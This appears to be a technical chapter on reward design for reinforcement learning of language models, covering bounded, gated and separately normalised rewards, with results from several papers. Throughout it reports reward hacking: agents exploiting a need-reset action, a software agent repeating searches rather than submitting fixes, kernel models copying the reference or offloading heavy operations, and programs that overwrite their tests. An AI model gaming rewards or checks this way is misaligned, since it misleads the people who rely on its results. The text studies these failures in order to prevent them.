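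The agent also has three needs, which start at 0.5 and grow with every step up to a maximum of 1. Seeing something new relieves one need a little, picking up an object relieves another, and opening a door relieves the third. The total drive $D$ is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. Each step pays the reduction in drive. Over an episode of $T$ steps the payments telescope, as in potential-based shaping:

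$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

The same limit holds when later rewards are discounted. Researchers call such a reward homeostatic because the agent receives it for keeping needs near a set point. Some have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as a safer target for optimisation.

Metoyer then gave the agents a way to tamper with the reward by making one of their seven actions, which had previously done nothing, reset all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step earns the full 0.75, which is the most an episode can earn without solving the task. On 200 sampled layouts of each task, the best solving route that Metoyer checked, which included one or two resets, always earned at least 1.46. The agents could therefore earn more by solving the task than by tampering alone.

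With the reset available, only 2 of 80 agents learned to solve DoorKey. Without it, 71 of 80 did, starting from the same random seeds. In KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 agents succeeded with the reset and all 20 succeeded without it. The 80 DoorKey seeds cover four settings, combining slow or fast growth of needs with normalised or unnormalised advantages. The table shows the controls for slow growth with normalisation.

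| Rewards and actions in DoorKey | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, each reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| The same, each reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| The same, each reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The need reward helped a lot until the agents could satisfy the need directly, and then it was worse than no extra reward. Agents with a free reset collected 93% to 96% of the cap, but their total reward was less than half of what they would have earned by taking a route that solved the task.

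### Why the agents failed

These agents' choice of actions stayed close to random, and they did not become fixated on the reset. They used it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew fast, compared with the 14% expected by chance. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task, in which agents reset more often when needs grow faster.

The suggested explanation is that an agent acting at random resets its needs about once every seven steps, which should already earn most of the cap. It can gain little more from the needs except by timing its resets better. It also reaches the goal so rarely that the frequent small rewards drown out the occasional large one. The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, usually early, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly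 learned the task first.

Metoyer stresses that the explanation is untested. Metoyer did not measure a purely random agent, and could not isolate the effect of normalisation, because without it even agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey. The experiments covered two tasks, one learning algorithm and essentially one set of training parameters, including a fixed bonus for random behaviour. A smaller bonus might have changed the result. The calculation that solving the task yields more reward was done after the experiments and assumes that the agent sees the whole grid, whereas the agents in the experiments saw only the squares in front of them. Metoyer registered 23 hypotheses in advance, and 9 of them failed.

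The same experiments give mixed evidence on whether a bound keeps learning stable. An agent can relieve the same need repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again, even without the reset. With normalisation off, no agent with the capped reward got into this loop in DoorKey. All 20 agents with an uncapped bonus for such events did, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. With normalisation on, 9 of 20 agents with the capped reward got into the loop when needs grew fast, and 18 of 20 did when needs grew even faster. At the fastest rate tested, the looping agents' total reward was negative because their other needs kept growing. In KeyCorridor, only one of 80 agents was still picking up the key repeatedly at the end of training, and it still solved the task.

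A cap limits the size of a reward before normalisation rescales the advantages, which may be why the cap gave less protection with normalisation on. A bound can still help, since PAR, which bounds the reward, made the critic's loss steadier. But training with the log score on HotpotQA ran without trouble, even though that score has no lower bound.

### The price of the exploit

Penalizing each use of the reset worked, although the cap had not. A random agent resets on one step in seven. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 reduces its return by about 0.14 over an episode, far less than the 0.75 it can collect. A penalty of 0.1 reduces its return by about 1.43, so resetting at random produces a net loss. This arithmetic fits the sharp change between the two penalties. The change surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the task at a penalty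 of 0.1.

The cap limited how much reward an agent could get from the reset, but it did not make that reward harder to get. A learner can still favour an exploit that carries no penalty and yields the full capped amount, even when the intended behaviour yields twice as much, if that behaviour is much harder to find. The experimenter could add a penalty only because they knew which action was the exploit. A designer who trains a language model against a bounded reward usually does not know in advance which outputs to penalise.

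## Paying secondary rewards only when the main goal is met

A designer who adds a speed bonus to a reward for passing tests cannot foresee every exploit, but a fast program that gives wrong answers clearly deserves no bonus. The most common design pays it one anyway, because it simply adds the two rewards with a weight on the secondary one:

$$r = c + w\,l$$

Here $c$ is the main reward, $l$ is the secondary reward and $w$ is the weight on $l$. A policy can earn $w$ without solving anything. If $l$ is easier to earn than $c$, training tends to raise $l$ first.

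In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) saw this happen at NVIDIA when they trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 steps, nearly every answer met the length limit, but correctness had fallen. Correctness later partly recovered, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

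Halving the weight on length, an obvious remedy, made little difference to the share of long answers when Liu and colleagues tried it on a model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers to the 2024 AIME problems ran past 4,000 tokens. GRPO cut this to 2.1% with equal weights and to 2.3% with the weight on length halved.

A rough calculation shows why halving $w$ did so little. Training with equal weights lowered AIME accuracy by 5.2 points, from 55.4% to 50.2%, and raised the share of answers within the limit by 83.5 points. That change increases the total reward whenever $w$ is above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06. The calculation compares only two policies and uses test scores instead of training rewards, so the true break-even point could be somewhat different, but it is still far below 0.5.

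GRPO's normalisation makes an ungated length reward more harmful. If all 16 answers to a prompt are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length term, and normalisation cancels that term's weight. Short wrong answers therefore get the same advantages at a weight of 0.01 as at a weight of 1.

### What the gate changes

A gate pays the secondary reward only if the main one reaches a threshold $t$:

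$$r = \begin{cases} c + w\,l & \text{if } c \ge t \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Researchers also call this a conditioned reward. With a binary main reward and $t = 1$, a correct, short answer receives a reward of $1 + w$.

The gate changes when a long answer earns more reward than a short one. Suppose a long attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p_L$ and a short one with probability $p_S$. Under the plain sum, a short attempt earns $p_S + w$ on average, so a long attempt does better only if it raises the chance of success by more than $w$. Under the gate, a short attempt earns $(1 + w)\,p_S$ on average, so a long attempt does better only if $p_L$ is more than $1 + w$ times $p_S$.

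| Problem, with $w = 0.25$ | Long attempt | Short attempt, plain sum | Short attempt, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: $p_L = 0.20$, $p_S = 0.05$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Easy: $p_L = 0.95$, $p_S = 0.90$ | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.13 |

With the plain sum, the policy should learn to give short answers to both problems, even though it then solves the hard one only a quarter as often. The gate should lead it to reason at length about the hard problem and keep only the easy one brief.

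The 7-billion-parameter model behaved much like this. With the gate and GRPO, 29.2% of its answers on the AIME exceeded the limit, compared with 2.7% on the easier MATH problems. The next table gives the AIME results, including those for GDPO, an algorithm proposed by Liu and colleagues that normalises the two rewards separately.

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over-length | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over-length |
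|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Ungated | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Ungated | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Gated | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At equal weights, the gate raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 points under GDPO, but also led to many more long answers. The model scored 55.4% before training, and GRPO with the gate and equal weights still left it slightly below that.

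The table also shows a case where lowering the weight worked better than gating. Under GRPO, an ungated reward with a weight of 0.25 reached the same 53.3% accuracy as the gated reward at full weight, with 4.9% of answers over the limit instead of 29.2%. The gate had an advantage only at higher accuracy, where gated runs reached 56.8% and 57.7% and no ungated run passed 54.7%. Liu and colleagues tried no weight below 0.25. If the break-even point is near 0.06, an ungated weight of 0.05 might have closed some of the gap.

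The AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little, even though the model answered each problem 16 times. The tables give one figure per setting for these runs and don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards first and normalises the total, which discards some information. Take two answers to one prompt and two binary rewards, so that each answer has a total of 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages of the two answers. (Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation with $n-1$, which gives 0.71 where the formula used earlier would give 1.)

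| Totals | Normalising the sum | Normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 1, each answer earning a different reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An answer that beats the other on both counts gets no more credit from GRPO than one that beats it on a single count. GDPO, like *MO-GRPO* before it, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

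$$A_i = w_1 A_i^{(1)} + w_2 A_i^{(2)}$$

It then normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO provides a learning signal even when every answer has the same total reward. In their example, three answers receive 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The claim fails when the two rewards are weighted equally. If two binary rewards add up to 1 for every answer, their normalised values are exact opposites and cancel.

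More importantly for setting priorities, separate normalisation also preserves the ungated length term's weight $w$ in groups where every answer is wrong and the correctness term is therefore zero. GDPO keeps the weight because its final division uses one number for the whole batch, whereas under GRPO the weight cancels out.

The best-replicated evidence for GDPO comes from a different task, in which models learned to call external tools in a required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct format. In a variant of GRPO that kept the summed reward and dropped only the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format.

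### When a correct answer loses out

Separate normalisation can also give the secondary reward too much influence. In a group of 16 answers where only one is too long, that answer's length advantage is −3.87, because rare outcomes get advantages of large magnitude. If half the answers are correct, including the long one, its correctness advantage is only +1, so its total is −2.87, far below the −0.74 of a short wrong answer.

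Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this advantage priority inversion. Their method, PAPO, changes how the two advantages combine. With $A_c$ for the main advantage, $A_l$ for the secondary one and $\alpha$ for its weight, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

$$A = \begin{cases} A_c + \alpha A_l & \text{if the two do not conflict in sign} \\[4pt] A_c\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha\,|A_l|}{|A_c|}\right)\right] & \text{if they do} \end{cases}$$

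The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the bracket is always positive. A conflicting secondary reward can shrink the main advantage almost to zero but cannot reverse it. PAPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation again. The table compares three rules on the group of 16, with all weights set to 1.

| Answers | Ungated, advantages added | Ungated, PAPO | Gated, advantages added |
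|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct and short | +1.26 | +1.11 | +2.13 |
| 1 correct but long | −2.87 | −0.18 | +0.12 |
| 8 wrong and short | −0.74 | −0.95 | −1.88 |

PAPO restores the right order, and Yuan and colleagues prove that it always ranks an answer with a positive main advantage above one with a negative main advantage. The final normalisation preserves this order but can change an advantage's sign. Here it moves the long correct answer's advantage from just above zero to −0.18, so training makes that answer slightly less likely. A plain gate does better in this group because it leaves that answer with a positive advantage.

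Neither method protects a long correct answer from being penalised when the whole group is correct. Suppose three correct answers are short and one is long. Under the gate with $w = 1$, their rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1, and GRPO gives the long one an advantage of −1.73. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantage. With GDPO the advantage is $-1.73\,w$ before the division across the batch, so a small weight at least reduces the penalty. The proof for PAPO covers only answers whose main advantage is not zero. Here all the main advantages are zero, so only the length term remains, and the final normalisation brings the long answer's advantage back to −1.73.

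It can also happen in mixed groups. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are correct and a fraction $s$ are both correct and short, a long correct answer falls below the mean of the gated rewards whenever

$$w\,s > 1 - p$$

With rewards of 2, 2, 1 and 0, the long correct answer gets −0.30. Lowering the weight to 0.25 raises it to +0.24.

Often this is what the designer wanted, since the shorter of two correct answers should win. But one group is poor evidence of how reliable a method is. If a short method works 80% of the time and a group samples it three times, all three attempts will succeed in about half of such groups. In those groups, GRPO favours it over a longer method that never fails, and does so as strongly for a small bonus as for a large one. Groups in which the short method fails favour the longer one, so the outcome depends on how often each kind of group occurs.

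Gates and PAPO differ most when every answer is wrong. The gate then gives no update, while PAPO reinforces the shorter wrong answers, again at full strength whatever the value of $\alpha$. Yuan and colleagues regard such distinctions among failures as useful information that gates discard. That may be true for some secondary goals, but rewarding brevity on problems the policy cannot yet solve could discourage the longer reasoning it needs.

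PAPO's measured results are good. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens and averaged the scores over six benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9% | 87.6% |

More than 40% of the lead over GRPO comes from the 2024 AIME, where PAPO solved 21 of 30 problems and GRPO solved 14. On a tool-use benchmark the lead was smaller, 89.9% to 87.7%, and both methods averaged the same number of tool calls. Yuan and colleagues present GDPO as the gating baseline, but they define the length reward without requiring a correct answer, so the comparison may not have tested a gate.

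PAPO also works with PPO, where each token has its own advantage. Two critic outputs each predict the return for one reward, and the rule combines the resulting advantages token by token. Average accuracy on the same mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.6% with ordinary PPO to 56.6% with PAPO. In a separate test, most of the improvement came from the rule and only about one percentage point from the extra critic output.

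### Gated rewards for software agents

An agent that works over many steps offers more chances to collect secondary rewards. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. The main reward depended on how the attempt ended:

| Outcome | Main reward |
|---|---|
| The agent never submits | −2 |
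| It submits without changing any code | −1 |
| It submits a change that fails the tests | 0 |
| It submits a change that passes | 10 |

Each step could also earn up to 0.4 for a well-formatted action, a tool call that ran without error and the choice of a useful tool. When the researchers added all the rewards together, five extra tool calls were enough to cancel the difference in reward between never submitting and submitting a failed fix. The agents learned to repeat a text-search command until they ran out of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% in 100 training steps, while the total reward kept rising.

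Gated Reward Accumulation gives the step rewards only if the agent submits a change to the code. Within each step, a second gate rewards tool use only if the software could parse the action. The share of attempts ending in a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps.

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because at the same point the agent had changed the code in only 22.4% of attempts, so in about 71% it submitted nothing. Before reinforcement learning, it submitted nothing in 28% of attempts. The paper's other main figure, a modification rate of 23.8%, comes from a different checkpoint, after 25 steps. Throughout training, the agent fixed 0.2% of the bugs, the same share as before. On a second benchmark, of Linux kernel crashes, it changed the code in 42% of attempts, up from 12%, but fixed none of the crashes.

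The gate prevented the collapse, since submissions and code changes both fell to zero without it. But most of the rise in submissions probably came from the main reward, which is 1 point higher for an empty submission than for none. Sun and colleagues also tested a gate that opened only for solved tasks. It almost never opened, yet submissions and code changes still increased, which supports this explanation. They increased more slowly than with a gate that opened for any submission, so the step rewards helped somewhat.

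A threshold that the policy can reach can still be exploited. Once the agent has changed a single line, every earlier step counts towards the reward, so a long search followed by a trivial edit earns more than the same edit made immediately. Sun and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but a longer run with a more capable model might produce it.

### Rewarding variety among correct answers

A gated reward can also encourage variety, to counter the narrowing effect of binary rewards. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a bonus to answers that differ from the others in their group. One version of their method, DIVER, measures how little the wording overlaps, and another measures the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others. The bonus is capped, its weight shrinks during training, and only correct answers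 receive it.

The last rule was essential. When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, answers grew extremely long and test accuracy dropped sharply, because a longer answer can differ in more ways. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor.

With the gate, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a modified clipping rule and 41.8% for the best competing exploration method. The benefit was larger when the model had many attempts. On the 2025 AIME, DIVER solved 50% of the problems within 32 attempts, 6.7 points more than the competing exploration method, though that is only two more of the 30 problems.

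Hu and colleagues also describe the bonus as potential-based shaping and prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof does not cover their actual bonus, because the potential they use is not zero at the end of the rollout. It equals the diversity of the finished answer, so the policy keeps the whole bonus. The bonus is in effect an ordinary extra reward, and the gate protects against the harm that ungated bonuses caused in their own experiment.

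Under GRPO, the ceiling and the shrinking weight have less effect than they seem to. If every answer in a group is correct, only the bonuses differ, and their weight makes no difference until it is almost zero. The ceiling matters in such a group only if some answers reach it, because it then narrows the gaps between the bonuses. However, the differences in bonuses do give the policy something to learn from these saturated prompts.

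### When the gate never opens

The main objection to gating is that the secondary reward has almost no effect during a cold start, when the policy almost never succeeds. For example, correct answers can be compared by speed only if a group contains at least two of them. With groups of eight, about 1% of groups do at a 2% success rate, and about half do at 20%.

The effect of withholding a secondary reward until the main goal is met depends on what the reward is for. Withholding a speed bonus from programs that don't work loses nothing, because the policy still gets at least the signal it would get from the tests alone. But if the secondary reward teaches a skill the policy needs in order to succeed, such as calling tools in the right format, the gate withholds that reward when the policy most needs it.

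When Liu and colleagues trained a model to write programs, they gated the length reward on passing every test but left a third reward, for code that compiles and runs without errors, ungated. A program that crashes cannot pass the tests, so this third reward supports the main goal. On one benchmark, GDPO with the third reward cut the share of faulty programs from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the average share of tests passed barely moved. Across all four benchmarks and both algorithms, the average share of tests passed changed by between −3.3 and +2.4 points, so even a sensible ungated reward can somewhat reduce performance on the main goal.

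A **soft gate** gradually increases the weight of the secondary reward as the main reward rises. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recounts one practitioner's experience with a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search tool. The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The secondary score $S$ added credit for basing answers on the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for excessive, repeated and malformed searches.

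With a plain weighted sum, the training reward climbed to about 0.50 by step 1,000, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training broke down at step 1,302. Verma suspected that answers were running into the length limit and doubled it, but training broke down again. The replacement was

$$r = F_1 + g\,S, \qquad g = F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The gate $g$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped.

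The smooth curve probably helps because an answer with partial overlap still earns some secondary reward, which lets the policy learn good search habits before it can answer perfectly. Verma argues that the curve helps by keeping the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward, so this cannot be the reason. The benefit requires a graded main reward. With a binary one, the formula takes only two values, 0 and 0.73, and becomes a hard gate. The soft gate also gives no secondary reward when F1 is zero for every answer in a group.

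Gating penalties also means that a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for wasteful searching. If the penalties are large, a perfect answer can even earn less than a wrong one. Its reward is $1 + 0.73\,S$, which is below zero when $S$ is under about −1.37. A designer who gates penalties should limit their total so that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

There is little evidence for this gate. In Verma's tests, an ungated version kept training but got worse, and a version with a constant gate did worst of the alternatives. Training on F1 alone collapsed, so the secondary rewards seem to have helped stabilize training. Most of the experiments that removed one component at a time were unfinished. Two evaluations of the same final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a discrepancy Verma acknowledges is unresolved. A gap that large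 could hide or exaggerate the effect of any gate.

For very hard tasks, Verma advises raising the success rate before gating any rewards, by imitating worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. Sun and colleagues trained their agent to imitate about 3,000 attempts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The agent was already changing code in about a fifth of its attempts when the gate came into use.

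A designer can also delay the secondary reward. For a refinement such as speed, it is safer to leave the bonus out until, say, a fifth of attempts succeed, and then give it only to successful attempts. Giving a secondary reward ungated at first and gating it later makes sense only for skills that lead to success. The policy learned to satisfy the length reward within about 100 steps, for example, so a gate added later would have had to undo established behavior.

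**Secondary rewards only on failure.** *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the usual condition and applies its secondary reward only when every answer in a group is wrong. This reward comes from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO with the verifier's rewards. When every answer is wrong, GRPO would have no signal, so the step scores provide one.

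Such groups are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems and on 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved average accuracy over six benchmarks by about 20% for this model and about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. When they trained directly on a combined step score, the score rose but the number of correct answers stayed flat.

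The method relies on the process reward model exactly where it is least trustworthy. Its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but on the harder set it gave low scores to many correct solutions. Agrawal and colleagues reduce the danger by using only relative scores. For step $j$ of answer $i$, they add up the scores $r_{i,k}$ of that step and all later ones,

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

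and normalise these sums over all the steps in the group. As in ordinary GRPO, shifting or rescaling all the sums together then has no effect, which rules out one form of reward hacking.

This kind of gate does not rule out padding. Suppose two wrong answers have three and six steps, and every step scores 0.5. The scores from the first step onward sum to 3.0 in the long answer and 1.5 in the short one, which gives their first steps advantages of +1.84 and 0. Training would reinforce the opening of the longer answer although its steps are no better. A designer using this kind of gate should track the number of steps in failed answers as well as accuracy.

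## Making the main reward depend on a validity check

A gate on the speed bonus cannot stop a program that overwrites its tests, like program D in the running example, because the main reward itself is false. Stopping it takes a gate on validity:

$$r = v \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is the main score, and $v$ is 1 for valid output and 0 otherwise, as before. The validity check might require that code compiles, that it leaves the test files unchanged, that an answer parses, or that a program's results match a reference.

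### A gate, a bonus or a penalty

A designer could instead add a bonus $b$ for valid output, or subtract a penalty $b$ for invalid output. Under GRPO these are the same design, because the two rewards differ only by a constant:

$$s + b\,v = \bigl[s - b\,(1 - v)\bigr] + b$$

Only the size of $b$ matters. The table compares a gate against a small bonus and a large penalty. The score is the share of tests reported as passing.

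| Output | Gate | Bonus of 0.2 | Penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, passes 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Valid but empty, passes none | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Overwrites the tests, which report 10 of 10 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Does not compile | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

With the small bonus, tampering still earns the most. Unlike the gate, a penalty has to be tuned, because it reliably prevents this only if it is larger than any possible difference in score. A penalty above 1 is enough for a score between 0 and 1, but no fixed penalty is large enough for a score without a ceiling, such as a program's speed.

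A large penalty also rewards programs just for being valid. Suppose three valid programs pass 10, 6 and 0 tests, and a fourth does not compile. With the gate, the valid program that passes no tests has an advantage of −0.94, the same as the one that does not compile. With the penalty, its advantage is −0.03, so training hardly discourages it.

That can help a policy that rarely produces valid output, since a gate gives such a policy little to learn from. (With an all-or-nothing reward, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found that a model starting near 3.5% success learned after a plateau, while a smaller one starting near 0.5% never did.)

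A gate that gives invalid output a reward of 0 can fail when scores can be negative, as reward model scores often are. A valid answer that scores −0.5 would earn less than an invalid one. Invalid output should therefore receive a reward at or below the lowest valid score.

### Well-formed wrong answers

Many training set-ups for mathematics include a separate reward for format, such as putting the final answer in a box. Let a correct answer earn $a$, a wrong but well-formed answer $b$, and a malformed answer $c$. Every answer that the verifier accepts is well formed, so the reward is

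$$r = c + (a - b)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + (b - c)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{well formed}]$$

In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive how this affects the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Each update pulls the policy towards reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight $(a-b)\,P_{\text{correct}}$, and towards reasoning that leads to well-formed answers, with weight $(b-c)\,P_{\text{format}}$. Here $P_{\text{correct}}$ and $P_{\text{format}}$ are the current probabilities that the policy's answer is correct and that it is well formed.

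On a hard problem $P_{\text{correct}}$ is tiny, so format accounts for most of the total weight. The table shows its share when 80% of answers are well formed.

| Rewards for correct, well-formed wrong, malformed | Hard problem, 1% correct | Easy problem, 70% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 90% | 11% |
| 1, −0.5, −1 | 96% | 28% |
| 1, 0, 0 (format gate) | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows why a negative reward for well-formed wrong answers does not solve the problem. As Zhou and colleagues point out, only the differences between rewards matter, and here a well-formed wrong answer still earns 0.5 more than a malformed one. Setting the two rewards equal removes this incentive and turns the format reward into a gate.

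The weights somewhat overstate the risk, because the pull also depends on how much the reasoning behind well-formed answers differs from the policy's usual reasoning. Once every answer is well formed, there is no difference and the pull disappears. The risk is greatest while the policy is still learning the format, particularly if the easiest way to finish with a well-formed answer is to stop reasoning early and guess.

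GRPO makes this worse on hard problems because even a tiny format reward, like the length reward, acts at full strength when every answer is wrong. If one of eight wrong answers is malformed, training reinforces the other seven.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that divides each part of the reward by its probability. In the first row, format's share then falls to 10% on every problem. But the correction needs an estimate of $P_{\text{correct}}$, which is hard to get from a group of eight answers at a 1% success rate, because 92% of such groups contain no correct answer. A format gate is simpler if the policy already produces the right format often enough to learn.

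### Paying for speed only when the output is correct

Program-speed optimisation shows what happens after a policy has learned to pass the validity check. The programs are kernels, which run on graphics processors (GPUs) and do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. KernelBench, the usual benchmark, has 250 tasks, each with a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model tries to write a faster replacement in a GPU language such as CUDA or Triton. A test program runs both programs on random inputs, compares their outputs and measures the speed-up.

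In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 of these tasks. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed-up, and an incorrect one earned 0. Later projects kept the gate but limited the reward for speed:

- Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, give a correct kernel 1 plus its speed-up, which they cap at 3.
- Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, give a correct kernel $\sigma(1 + \text{speed-up} - 1.8)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid.
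- *AMDKernelVault* (2026) adds 0.4 for compiling, 1 for correct output and $0.375\,(\log_2 \text{speed-up})^2$ for kernels faster than the reference. The speed term reaches its cap of 1.5 at a fourfold speed-up.

*AMDKernelVault* gives credit for compiling to help training while correct kernels are rare. Baronio and colleagues tried a similar reward and found that the model learned to write kernels that compiled but did not work. Under this reward, a kernel that reliably compiles but does nothing useful earns 0.4. An attempt at a working kernel that matches the reference when it succeeds, and fails to compile otherwise, earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 29% of the time.

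Even when the reward gives no credit for compiling, correctness may improve faster than speed. Tehrani and colleagues raised the share of GPT-5's single attempts that were correct from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that also beat the standard PyTorch compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Among correct kernels, the share that beat the compiler fell from 34% to 28%, perhaps because the newly solved tasks were harder to speed up.

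### Trivial ways to be correct

The easiest way to match a reference program is to copy it. Under the reward in *Kevin*, a copy earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, while an original kernel that runs at half the reference's speed earns 0.8. Baronio and colleagues saw frequent copying when they trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, which rarely wrote a working kernel of its own. When a copy is the only success in its group, GRPO reinforces it strongly.

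They switched to the 32-billion-parameter model, which could solve more tasks legitimately, but it found a subtler shortcut. On tasks that combine several operations, it rewrote only the simple ones and left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a reward of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. This prevents the shortcut, but it also rules out programs that sensibly leave one operation to a well-optimised library.

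Liu and colleagues call this kind of shortcut lazy optimisation. During their training, the share of kernels at least as fast as the reference rose steadily, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps. They found the same pattern in AutoTriton, an earlier model trained for correctness alone. On the second level of KernelBench, 30.6% of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

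The rewards encourage caution. Suppose a policy can either write a safe kernel that always works and runs as fast as the reference, or attempt one that is twice as fast but might fail. The last column shows how often the attempt must succeed to earn more on average than the safe kernel.

| Reward | Safe kernel | Twice as fast | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
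| Liu and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.77 | 72% |
| *AMDKernelVault*, if failed attempts compile | 1.4 | 1.78 | 73% |

If the reward were the speed-up alone, the attempt would have to work only 50% of the time. Any fixed reward for correctness raises this threshold, and so does a reward curve that flattens as speed increases. A designer who wants bold optimisation should therefore keep the fixed part small once the policy is reliably correct.

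Liu and colleagues instead added rewards based on a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, so that easing real bottlenecks earned more reward. On the second level, their final 14-billion-parameter model produced kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference in 31.6% of cases, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

Giving the policy several turns can also make ambitious attempts less risky. In *Kevin*, the model saw the test results and revised its kernel, and each version earned its own score plus discounted credit for later versions, with a discount factor of 0.4. Suppose the first version fails, the second matches the reference and the third is twice as fast. The first version earns

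$$0 + 0.4 \times 1.3 + 0.16 \times 2.3 = 0.89$$

The broken kernel still scores 0, but the policy gets credit for starting in a useful direction. With 16 trajectories of eight turns each, the models from single-turn and multi-turn training both produced correct kernels for 82% of the test tasks. Multi-turn training raised the average speed-up of the best kernels from 0.85 to 1.10, counting unsolved tasks as 0.

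### The AI CUDA Engineer

Some programs pass the correctness check without doing the required computation. The best-known case came from the AI CUDA Engineer, which Robert Tjarko Lange and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI released in February 2025. Language models proposed kernels, an evolutionary search selected the best, and the models then tried to improve them. The system did not use reinforcement learning or change the models' parameters, but selecting for measured speed favours exploits in much the same way as training does.

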